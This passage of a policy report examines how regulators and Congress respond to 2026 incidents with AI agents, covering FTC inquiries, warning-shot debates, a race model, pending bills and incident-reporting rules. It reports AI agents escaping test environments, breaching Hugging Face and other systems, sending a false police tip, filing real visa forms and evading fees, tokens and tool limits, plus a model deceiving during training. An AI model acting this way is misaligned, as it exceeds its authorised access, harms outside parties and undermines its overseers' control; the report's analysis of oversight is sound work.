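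The FTC's treatment of the two developers is only partly consistent with targeting, because both received document demands on the same day, and the agency may have demanded testimony from OpenAI's executives without saying so. In early October, the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump set up and Ferguson co-chairs, had responded to what it considered Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems. According to Curi, it ordered the whole industry to report incidents immediately and fix them. An official who wanted to punish Anthropic would be unlikely to choose a rule that binds its competitors equally, though the word "fraudulent" suggests some hostility.

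Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, suspects the opposite, that the inquiry may be too gentle. In a 4 October interview (ABC News, *'This Week' Transcript 10-4-26*, 2026), she advised taking reports of it "with a huge grain of salt". Her best guess was that it was a kind of insurance policy or "an effort to maintain political leverage". She argued that the administration had repeatedly let corporate lawbreakers off, and she found it hard to believe that the administration would entertain AI executives at the White House and send them a credible subpoena the next morning.

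Khan spoke ten days before the FTC sent its long, legally binding demands, which weaken her claim that the inquiry was not credible. They don't affect her point about leverage, because an investigation that an agency can drop at any moment has to be serious to give it leverage. Khan also has a stake in the question, since Ted Cruz questioned the FTC's motives in 2023, when she led it.

In the same interview, Khan said officials should investigate "what's even really going on behind the curtain here". She said executives were describing their agents as out of control, while news reports suggested the companies had known of the problem. She noted that her FTC had brought cases against companies with inadequate cybersecurity, and she thought a pattern of dangerous behaviour by agents raised serious questions if the companies carried on as before. She did not endorse Ferguson's inquiry, but someone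 who distrusts his motives and still wants the facts has reason to hope his staff do the work well.

Zoom's case supports that hope. The argument's weakness is that an official whose aim predates the incident chooses where to look. If the aim is to embarrass one company, an honest inquiry into it may produce accurate findings and still mislead the public about the industry, because nobody has investigated the other companies.

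For that reason, the FTC's next steps will be better evidence of its motives than its first ones were. According to Curi, the agency has said it will send demands to more organisations. If these include other large developers whose models have misbehaved in testing, and the questions are much the same, the charge of targeting will be hard to sustain, even if Ferguson wanted the inquiry long before any model escaped.

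## What incident-driven investigations leave behind

Officials eventually lose interest in an incident, and most incidents lead to little lasting change. The Italian investigation of OpenAI had more effect. A court in Rome annulled the fine, but the company had long since introduced the age checks that the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, wanted.

### The issue-attention cycle

In *Up and Down with Ecology*, a 1972 essay about concern over pollution, the American economist Anthony Downs described how public interest fades. He thought attention to many problems goes through five stages, nearly always in the same order.

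In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and specialists may worry about it, but most people don't. Downs noticed that conditions are often worse at this stage than once the public becomes concerned. In the next stage, "alarmed discovery", a dramatic event makes people notice the problem. They are alarmed, but also very confident that the country can solve it quickly if it tries.

In the third stage, people realize that solving the problem would usually take a lot of money and require somebody to give up something they like, because the problem often comes from an arrangement that benefits many people. Traffic jams and smog, for example, exist because people want to drive. Interest then declines as some people get discouraged, others feel threatened by the remedy, and the rest get bored. By then, another problem is usually entering its own stage of alarmed discovery.

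Downs called the last stage the post-problem stage. Attention stays low, with occasional revivals, but the agencies and programmes created during the enthusiasm usually survive. He therefore thought that problems that have been through the cycle get more attention and effort, on average, than those that haven't.

Downs expected this pattern when a problem hurts a minority, comes from arrangements that benefit the majority or a powerful few, and stops being exciting. The problem of AI agents escaping from tests meets the first two conditions, but it may stay exciting for some time because the models keep improving and each new ability is news.

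DeLeo and colleagues liken Downs's "alarmed discovery" to Birkland's focusing events, but note that Birkland, unlike Downs, expects some events to change institutions and attitudes for the long term. Even so, Birkland argues that an event only speeds up a change already under way and can't produce a policy by itself.

### Narrative numbing

People may also be getting harder to alarm. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* (2026) attributes this to the COVID-19 pandemic, which flooded people with information, misinformation and partisan argument. The study covers 18 hurricanes, six each from before, during and after the pandemic. It tracks public interest in the storms over one year with Google Trends, which shows how often people search for a term relative to all searches. Interest was significantly lower during and after the pandemic than before it.

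With only six storms in each period, one hurricane as famous as Katrina in the first group could account for much of the difference. Search habits have also changed since late 2022, when people began asking chatbots some of the questions they used to type into Google. Searches measure public interest, whereas a small incident often needs only one interested official to draw scrutiny, as the Claude Code leak did.

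### Learning, and laws without learning

Even when an event leads to action, officials may not have learned much from it. Scholars distinguish two main kinds of learning. Instrumental learning is about a policy's tools and how well they work, while social learning is about the problem itself, including its causes and how people define it.

Suppose a pupil walks out of a primary school at lunchtime through a side gate. If the school fits a better latch, that is instrumental learning. If the staff also ask why he wanted to leave, and find that lunch is so noisy that several children dread it, they have begun to see the problem differently. If the governors instead vote money for ten more of the latch that failed, they have a new policy but have learned nothing from the incident.

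DeLeo and colleagues warn that a new law after a disaster is not evidence of instrumental or social learning, because many such laws just send more money to existing programmes without any review of whether those programmes work. OpenAI's new check that cached data belongs to the user who requested it was instrumental learning. A broad inquiry has a better chance of producing social learning, because its questions go beyond the fault. But if officials chose the questions years before the incident, they may only confirm what they already thought.

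### Oil spills and school shootings

The Exxon Valdez spill is the standard example of an event that produced a law. It broke a long deadlock in Congress, where one of the main disputes was whether a federal law should override stricter state liability laws. The tanker ran aground in March 1989, and several smaller spills kept the subject in the news in the following months. President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990.

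The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required double hulls on new tankers and phased out single-hulled ones over 25 years, raised the limits on what spillers had to pay, and made shipowners plan for large spills. It left the states free to be stricter. A double hull would probably have reduced the Exxon Valdez spill but not prevented it. One section bars any tanker that spilled more than a million gallons after 22 March 1989 from Prince William Sound, where the Exxon Valdez ran aground two days later. Little else in the Act was so specific to the accident, because people had been drafting most of it since the 1970s.

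School shootings get at least as much attention but seldom change the law. DeLeo and colleagues attribute this to conflict: when a subject is divisive enough, each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem to keep the other side's off the agenda. One exception came in June 2022, when Congress tightened background checks on gun buyers under 21 and funded mental health services, a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas. The law was modest, but it was the most significant federal gun law in nearly thirty years.

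Congress had also fought over oil spills for fourteen years, so the amount of conflict can't be the whole difference. But both sides of the oil debate wanted some kind of federal law. Shipowners, for example, disliked facing a different liability rule in every state. Opponents of gun control are mostly content with no new law.

### Regulation SCI

Much smaller failures have also produced lasting rules. In November 2014 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stock markets, adopted Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity (Regulation SCI). It requires exchanges and similar bodies to keep their computer systems reliable and secure.

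The SEC cited a series of technical faults to justify the rule. In March 2012 a software bug forced BATS, a stock exchange operator, to cancel the initial public offering of its shares on its own exchange. Two months later Nasdaq's systems delayed the first trades in Facebook's shares and left brokers unsure which of their orders had gone through. In August 2013, after the SEC had proposed the rule, Nasdaq halted trading in all its listed shares for about three hours because the system that distributes prices had failed.

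The first and last of these were small operational incidents. The Facebook delay may not have been, because brokers claimed hundreds of millions of dollars in losses. Together they look like the accumulation that O'Donovan found in flood policy, but the SEC itself compiled this list of faults, and a regulator that wants a rule will naturally list whatever supports it.

The agency also had a proposal ready. Since 1989, after the stock market crash of 1987, its staff had reviewed exchanges' systems under a voluntary programme. Congress's auditors had urged the agency to make compliance compulsory years before Regulation SCI mostly did so. The faults of 2012 and 2013 fit Birkland's claim well, because they sped up a change that the SEC had been considering for a decade or more.

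Regulation SCI does not cover brokers, so it left out Knight Capital, the company with the most expensive fault of the period. In August 2012, old code on one of Knight's eight servers sent millions of unintended orders into the market after the company had installed new trading software on only the other seven. Knight lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The SEC held a public discussion of trading technology two months later. It fined Knight $12 million under a separate rule on brokers' access to exchanges, which already applied to the company. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending Regulation SCI to the largest brokers, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

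### Rules that fit the incident badly

In *Oversight in Hindsight*, Christopher Carrigan and Cary Coglianese (2012) question the assumption behind many reforms that a calamity proves regulators failed. Sensible rules still leave some risk, because removing all of it would cost more than people are willing to pay. Suppose a country has 140 refineries and its rules hold the chance of a serious fire at each one to 1% a year. It will still have at least one such fire in about three years out of four. If its parliament rewrites the rules after every fire, it will often be rewriting rules that work. Meanwhile, a regulator that does its job badly may go a decade without a disaster by luck and attract no attention.

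This matters even more for small incidents, which happen under any rules. Even if a cache bug reveals a problem at an AI developer, it is weak evidence that the law on AI is inadequate.

Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act is the usual example of a rushed law. In May 1991, when newspapers had already been reporting dog attacks, a pit bull terrier badly injured a six-year-old girl in Bradford. Parliament passed the Act in about ten weeks. It banned four types of fighting dog. Owners and prosecutors then argued in court about whether particular dogs were of the pit bull type, since crossbreeds have no pedigree to prove it either way. Dogs of unlisted breeds continued to bite people, and in 1997 Parliament relaxed the rule requiring courts to order banned dogs destroyed.

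In their 2005 chapter *Pavlovian Innovation, Pet Solutions and Economizing on Rationality?*, the public administration scholars Christopher Hood and Martin Lodge compared British and German laws on dangerous dogs and doubted that such laws are a mere reflex. The title refers to the possible explanations. Ministers may have reacted to a headline, chosen a remedy they or their officials already favoured, or used whatever was nearest because they had no time to look further. The comparison suggests that a government's existing laws and institutions shape its response a good deal.

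If so, how well a rule fits depends less on speed than on preparation. Congress took seventeen months to pass the Oil Pollution Act and the British Parliament took ten weeks to pass the Dangerous Dogs Act, but the bigger difference is that specialists had already spent fourteen years working out the details of oil spill law.

### The argument over warning shots

AI safety writers call an incident a warning shot if it alerts people to a much larger danger without being a catastrophe itself. Many expect, and a few openly hope, that one will bring the regulation they want. The Option Space, a publication on AI geopolitics, quotes John Sherman, a former head of public engagement at the Center for AI Safety: "I hope something bad happens, and it's undeniable that AI caused it."

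Some people hope that an incident will make politicians take the risk of losing control of AI seriously. That risk sounds like science fiction, and most politicians have more pressing business, but one vivid event could persuade them to act where years of reports have not. ChatGPT's release had a similar effect in 2022. It harmed nobody, but governments that had ignored AI soon founded institutes to study its safety.

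Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a pause in frontier development, thinks it is a fantasy to hope that AI "warning shots" will come to the rescue. Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, imagines an AI system that controls machines in intensive care units and decides to let several thousand patients die. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update, while a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have settled on another explanation or stopped following the story, and part of the public has started arguing about end-of-life care. In her view, a warning works only on people who already know what such an event would mean, can recognise it quickly, and can see what to do next.

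Her example of a warning that failed is an Anthropic experiment in which a model behaved deceptively during training. Safety researchers had long agreed that such a result would be a reason to stop, but when it came, they argued about whether it counted.

The Hugging Face breach went better than her hospital scenario. OpenAI named its own models as the cause within about a week, so there was little confusion over who or what had done it. But her point about preparation still holds, since most of the members of Congress who reacted fastest were already working on AI.

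A comment under Elmore's post quotes a related objection by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Because nothing terrible happens in a near miss, people can disagree about whether it was a narrow escape or proof that the danger was exaggerated. Early failures also tend to look clumsy or funny, companies patch them, and people get used to them. This describes the thousands of minor agent incidents of 2026 rather well, but it fits the July breach less well because that breach did real damage to somebody else.

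Advocates who prepare the public run a different risk, which is losing credibility by warning too early. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argues that this happened to safety groups. After ChatGPT's release, they warned politicians about dangers that did not exist yet, such as AI help with making pathogens. Their written statements were careful, but people mostly remembered the worst case after short meetings and press coverage. When evidence then suggested that current models posed little biological risk, the groups looked as though they had raised a false alarm. Leicht also describes setbacks that outlasted the enthusiasm, including an organised opposition that formed to fight a California safety bill and could quickly reassemble for the next one.

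Leicht would have spent the period building government institutions that could gather expertise without provoking much resistance. Downs would probably have agreed, since institutions survive into the post-problem stage. But Leicht accepts that this advice depends on danger growing gradually, with visible, moderate harm before anything worse. In 2024 he listed systems that could escape their users among the technologies that did not yet exist. Such escapes had happened less than two years later, so the 2023 warnings were early rather than false. But politicians who remember only being told to worry about pathogens may not care about that difference.

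Elmore and Leicht both expect an event to achieve little without earlier work, but they differ on whether that work should be public persuasion or quiet institution-building.

The Option Space uses four past cases to examine when an alarming event leads to an international agreement. It finds that five things help: an established body with the expertise to draft a treaty, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, governments with aligned interests, and a solution that is ready to use.

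After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, governments agreed on two binding conventions within five months. Fallout had reached Scandinavia and Germany, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already had experts whom both sides of the Cold War trusted. The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 led to the Montreal Protocol two years later, but scientists and diplomats had already been working on the problem for more than a decade, and the chemical company DuPont had found profitable substitutes for the gases responsible. COVID-19 did far more harm than either, but governments disputed its origin and competed for vaccines, and the treaty that followed took over three years to negotiate and has no direct means of enforcement.

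Three Mile Island, the remaining case, is the closest to a small incident. It produced no treaty, but nine months later the American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect its own plants. After Chernobyl, the institute became the model for a worldwide body. An institution created after one incident can therefore become important only after a worse one.

The Option Space draws its five conditions from four cases, so the same cases can't be used to test them, and it calls its findings a rough map. The 2011 Fukushima accident shows how hard it is to generalize from so few cases. It had the same top severity rating as Chernobyl and the same agency to respond to it, yet it led only to a non-binding plan, perhaps because the obvious treaties already existed.

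### A race that warnings don't slow

A mathematical argument goes further and suggests that a warning would not restrain AI developers even if everybody understood it. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human intellectual work. AGI is worth V and costs I to build. It turns out safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, each rival suffers a loss D, whoever deployed it. The one who deploys second gets a share S of the prize. The expected payoffs are:

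Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A rival deploys when it gains more by leading than by following, which requires V to exceed I / ((1 − 2S)π). The term with D is the same in both lines and cancels, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision.

Suppose V = 20, I = 10, π = 0.8, D = 100 and S = 0, so the winner takes everything. The leader's expected payoff is 16 − 20 − 10 = −14 and the follower's is −20. Leading is better by 6, so each side rushes. If a warning shot then convinces both sides that a catastrophe would be ten times worse, D rises to 1,000 and the payoffs fall to −194 and −200. Leading is still better by 6, so each side still rushes.

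Tan adds that a warning can even speed up the race if each side believes it is the more careful one. Suppose each side puts the chance that its own AGI is safe at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.75. The expected loss from following, and so relying on the rival's AGI, is then 25 when D is 100 and 250 when D is 1,000. As D rises, the advantage of leading grows from 11 to 56.

Tan's algebra is correct, but the conclusion about warning shots depends on what a warning changes, and Tan considers only a rise in D. An agent's escape is at least as likely to lower π, by showing people that their systems are less safe than they thought, and π does not cancel. In the first example, if π falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the leader expects −62 and the follower −60, so both would wait. This objection is weaker when the prize, V, is huge. With V = 1,000, π would have to fall below 1% before waiting became better.

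A more important assumption is that if one side holds back, the other will certainly deploy. Suppose instead that there is some chance the rival will hold back too, and that each side gets zero if both do. In the first example, waiting is better once that chance exceeds 30%. After the warning raises D to 1,000, waiting is better once the chance exceeds 3%. The size of the catastrophe therefore matters a great deal once there is even a small chance that both sides will hold back.

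In a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), cooperation can last if the expected damage outweighs the advantage of going first. Tan replies that this model describes the time before a race starts, and that in a race already under way each side should expect the other to speed up. That is an empirical claim, which the algebra can't establish. A public incident might change that expectation, because each side sees the warning and knows that the other has seen it. OpenAI's pause in September is slight evidence that a developer will stop for a while after its own failures, though the pause lasted only days and its rivals did not have to join in.

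The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the winner takes all. If the follower kept 40% of the prize in the first example, the leader would expect −20.4 and the follower −13.6, and neither would rush. Several companies sell comparable AI systems today, and none has driven the others out. But the model concerns a future system so powerful that its owner would dominate everyone else, and people disagree about whether AGI would be like that.

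Tan also allows that a warning works if it is severe enough to make governments change the payoffs, for instance by requiring developers to post a deposit that they forfeit if they deploy without a safety certificate. This exception fits the rest of the evidence. The model therefore casts doubt on whether a warning will make developers restrain themselves, but not on whether it could make a legislature restrain them.

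### American bills after the July breach

By early December 2026 Congress had produced several serious AI proposals but no law. Some of the proposals predated the July breach at Hugging Face. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), published on 4 June, describes the Great American AI Act, a draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support overriding state AI laws. According to LawAI, a legal research group, Trahan wrote that the announcement of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model persuaded her. She was therefore responding to a new capability rather than an accident.

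The pair introduced part of that draft as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had caused the breach. The bill was almost certainly not a reaction to that admission, though the timing makes it look like one. It was introduced exactly seven weeks after the draft came out, and a press release carried by Capitol Releases describes seven weeks of feedback. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) has 21 July, the day of OpenAI's statement, in its file name.

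That summary already contains an emergency power that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model posing an imminent catastrophic risk for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding. On the same day, 23 July, other House members unveiled a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) presents this bill as a response to the breach. It may have been, but the idea was already in the other bill, which its sponsors had finished writing.

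| Proposal | Became public | Main content | Position on 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | 4 June, as a draft | A national framework that would override state AI laws for three years | Partly turned into the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | 23 July, later revised | Published safety plans, outside audits, emergency orders | Not passed |
| House "kill switch" bill | 23 July | Power to shut down or restrict risky models | Not passed |
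| SAFE AI Act | 19 November, as an outline | Government testers inside companies, binding standards, liability | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | 3 December | Government approval before a model's release | Just introduced |

Senators proposed more AI bills in the autumn, but none came to a vote. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Senator John Kennedy promised a kill switch bill, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and Josh Hawley had a safety bill, but that senators expected none of them to advance. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed their leaders for a vote on their bill, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, and Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that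 none had reached the floor by mid-September. A week later, Nix (2026) found little agreement on what to do in *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington*. This is roughly what Downs expected of the third stage, when people start to consider the costs.

The incidents did become part of the argument for the later bills. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Don Beyer, another sponsor, mentions "recent AI incidents" together with experts' warnings. Senator Adam Schiff, who introduced the MONITOR Act, also cited the loss of control over agents, but in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) he says that he has heard about AI's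 threat to humanity for years.

The content changed too. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act, and notes that none of them would override stronger state laws. Five months earlier, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on frontier developers. The Oil Pollution Act's sponsors also had to give up overriding state law. The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models improve, and require meaningful human oversight of their development. That comes closer to social learning than the June draft did, because it treats the pace of development as part of the problem.

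The breach may have caused this shift, but so may two other events. AI executives had themselves called for a slower pace in September, and Democrats won back control of Congress in the November elections. Hashim and colleagues don't try to separate these possible causes, and no one else can either, because they all happened within three months.

The proposals also differ in how well they fit the incident. OpenAI's models escaped while the company was testing them, before any release, so a licence to release a model would have come too late. The SAFE AI Act fits better because it would have government staff test models before a company used them, even internally, although a government test can go wrong too. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power covered internal use from the start. But the first version defined a catastrophic risk as a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion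 in damage, and a court might not have accepted a break-in at one company as evidence that harm on that scale was imminent.

All of these bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Its emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of its rules would start 18 months later. If the new Congress passed the bill in its first week, those rules would start in July 2028, two years after the breach.

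## Reporting duties and regular inspection as alternatives

Under the SAFE AI Act, government staff would test models whether or not anything had gone wrong. In the cases so far, most of the scrutiny began with news of a mishap. Political scientists have compared these two approaches since 1984, when Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz tried to explain why the US Congress appeared to neglect supervising federal agencies.

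### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) describes two ways for Congress to oversee agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, members look for trouble themselves by reading an agency's documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings on a sample of its work. In "fire alarm" oversight, they give citizens and interest groups access to information and a way to complain, and act when someone complains.

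McCubbins and Schwartz thought that Congress had sensibly chosen fire alarms over police patrols, and had not neglected its duty. A patrol spends most of its time on conduct that bothers nobody, and it covers so little that it misses violations voters care about. Members of Congress also get no credit for a patrol that finds nothing. With alarms, the people who complain do much of the work, and a member who solves their problem gets the credit.

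The fire-alarm theory of oversight describes how Congress relies on complaints to monitor agencies, so applying it to agencies that monitor companies is an extension. It fits American consumer protection fairly well, because the FTC relies mostly on complaints rather than inspections. But a complaint doesn't limit what officials do once they start investigating, and the oversight that follows can be reactive or opportunistic.

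### When outsiders can't see the incident

Oversight that relies on outside complaints works only if someone outside the company notices the problem, can tell who caused it and knows whom to tell. The ChatGPT cache bug met these conditions because users saw strangers' chat titles on their own screens, but many of the 2026 incidents with AI agents did not.

During testing in July, an Anthropic model sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The police had the tip all along but apparently had no reason to suspect that a machine had sent it.

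*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes two further delays. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. Google's Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google told the public nearly two months later, when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

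Incidents do sometimes come to light without the developer reporting them. Hugging Face, for example, reported its own breach before OpenAI said whose models were responsible. But Hugging Face is a software company, with staff who can recognise an intrusion. Outsiders are least likely to learn of a model that evades its developer's monitoring without affecting anyone else's systems, although such a case may reveal more about the company's controls than a leaked image does.

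Patrols can miss violations because they examine only a sample, as McCubbins and Schwartz pointed out. Suppose that a model tries to escape in one run out of every 10,000. An inspector who reads 500 randomly chosen run records has about a 5% chance of finding an attempt. She would do better to check whether the company's own monitors work, for example by planting a few fake escape attempts and seeing how many they catch.

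### What developers must report

A reporting duty falls between investigation triggered by an incident and regular inspection, because the company has to report its own incidents. Three sets of rules now apply to large developers.

| Rule | What a developer must report | To whom | How fast | Is the report public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | No, but the office reports to the Legislature each year |
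| EU AI Act | A "serious incident" with a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | No |
| White House mandate of October 2026 | "Incidents", with no definition | The Super Intelligence Force and those affected | Immediately | The force expects companies to tell the public |

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) sets out the four kinds of critical safety incident in California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), passed in 2025. The first is unauthorized access to a model's weights that results in death or injury. The second is the occurrence of a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The third is a developer's loss of control of a model that results in death or injury. The fourth is a model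 deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the deception clause covers events that have hurt nobody. If a thief copied a developer's most capable model, the developer would not have to report it under the clause on weights until somebody was injured. Californian officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research group GovAI. Fischer and Presta write that no breakout so far has clearly met the threshold. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect at the start of 2027, shorten the deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition.

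The deadlines also run from the discovery of an incident, so a company that monitors its models badly gets more time to report. If the false murder tip had been reportable, California's deadline would have run from late September, and the two months in which Anthropic failed to notice the tip would not have counted.

California exempts the reports from its public records law. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may share them with the Legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, after considering risks such as the loss of trade secrets. Starting on 1 January 2027, the office must also report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If developers apply the definition strictly, the first of these annual reports may contain very little.

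SB 53 also has elements of both older approaches. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents, as in fire-alarm oversight. Large developers must send the state confidential summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, whether or not an incident has occurred.

In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must track, document and report serious incidents, along with possible ways to correct them. The AI Act gives these developers no fixed number of days to report, but a separate article sets deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medicine. The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the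 environment.

The Hugging Face breach arguably did none of these things. The European Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches but isn't binding. OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office anyway. Fischer and Presta write that the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, although the Commission's spokesperson later described only requests for information. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission made clear in its reporting template that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. OpenAI's experience suggests that this assurance has some value in court but does not spare a company further questions.

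### The White House mandate

The American mandate followed an incident that did almost no harm. Anthropic had assigned a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, Hoefer explains, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. It filed one visa application in May and 19 in August, all incomplete. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

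Anthropic found these and other cases in late September. It contacted the State Department on Thursday 8 October and the White House's Super Intelligence Force the next day, according to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The force issued a statement to the whole industry the same day, saying that companies had to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and remedy any harm, and that this was "not optional".

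The force called what Anthropic had reported "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government and other systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published that day, describes cases with "minimal real-world impact". It covers models that exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around a token or a fee to reach restricted data, and used link shorteners to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic considers all of this much less severe than the cyberattacks it disclosed in July and September.

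Both descriptions are partly right. "Fraudulent" fits poorly for a form that a program filled in because a test page was broken, since fraud normally requires intent to deceive. But only Anthropic could say how small the incidents were, and it did not find an application filed in May until late September.

The mandate's wording is firmer than its legal basis. Curi and colleagues note that the force did not say how it would enforce the rule or what penalty a company would face for failing to report. The force referred to a memorandum of understanding with the developers, which is an agreement, not a statute. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls the directive a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

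Within about a week, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, published more careful voluntary guidance with the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency. According to Hoefer, the guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set. The definition applies even if the incident affects nobody outside the company. It excludes cases in which an attacker tricks the model, because the attacker is then the main cause. The guidance also covers near misses, events that created a foreseeable risk of a control incident but did not become one.

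The visa applications look like a control incident under this guidance, which has the broadest definition but is voluntary. They would not have been reportable in California, and probably not in Europe.

### The disclosure problem

Officials learn from a report only if the company is candid, and candour carries legal risk. Hoefer points out that a good report may say what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Engineers elsewhere need those facts to prevent the next incident, but plaintiffs, regulators and prosecutors can use them to prove what the company knew and when.

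As a rough calculation, suppose a company finds an incident nobody else has noticed. A broad inquiry would cost it $20 million in lawyers, staff time and delay, and reporting the incident has a 50% chance of starting one. Reporting therefore costs $10 million on average. If the company stays silent and the incident comes out anyway, an inquiry is certain and the company also pays a penalty, which SB 53 caps at $1 million per violation. The inquiry and one maximum penalty would cost $21 million in total, so silence is cheaper on average whenever the chance of discovery is below 10/21, or about 48%.

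If the law defines incidents so narrowly that the company had no duty to report this one, there is no penalty, and silence is cheaper whenever the chance of discovery is below 50%. The penalty at its present size therefore has little effect on this threshold. A $100 million penalty would lower it to about 8%. Protection for those who report would lower it to just under 10% if it cut the chance of a broad inquiry from 50% to 10%.

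The calculation leaves out conscience and reputation, and companies have disclosed more than it predicts. Anthropic published the visa case although no statute clearly required it to. It was preparing to sell shares and markets itself as careful, so it had investors and a reputation to consider. But the White House accused it of fraudulent use of government systems the same evening it reported this harmless mistake. A rival deciding whether to report a similar case would have reason to take that response into account.

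Each mandatory report also gives agencies more dates and admissions to use in their next set of questions. Anthropic's October report can't have started the inquiry into the two developers, which was already public, but the FTC's staff could have read the report before they sent their demands five days later.

A law that requires more reports may lead to more broad inquiries, at least at first, while companies argue for narrower definitions to avoid them. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) reviewed nine industries, from nuclear power to pesticides, and found the same conflict between learning from incidents and holding companies accountable. Few reporting systems manage both, because a voluntary scheme fails if people expect to be fined for using it. They suggest separate systems for the two purposes.

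### What aviation does

The best-known learning system grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly cleared the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for passing the warning to TWA's.

The FAA responded with a reporting scheme, and in 1976 it had NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, start collecting the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. NASA removes the names and shares the lessons. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, except where they concern accidents or crimes. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days will normally escape a fine or suspension even if the FAA learns of the violation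 some other way, though the agency can still record it.

The FAA gives up little by offering this protection. It does not impose penalties for honest mistakes, most of which it would never have heard about otherwise, and it keeps its inspectors, mandatory accident reports and right to act on other evidence.

The idea of sending reports to a body that cannot punish would be the easiest to apply to AI. NIST has no enforcement powers and could receive AI reports as NASA receives aviation ones. The White House's arrangement is close to the opposite, because Ferguson, the FTC's chair, also co-chairs the force that receives the reports.

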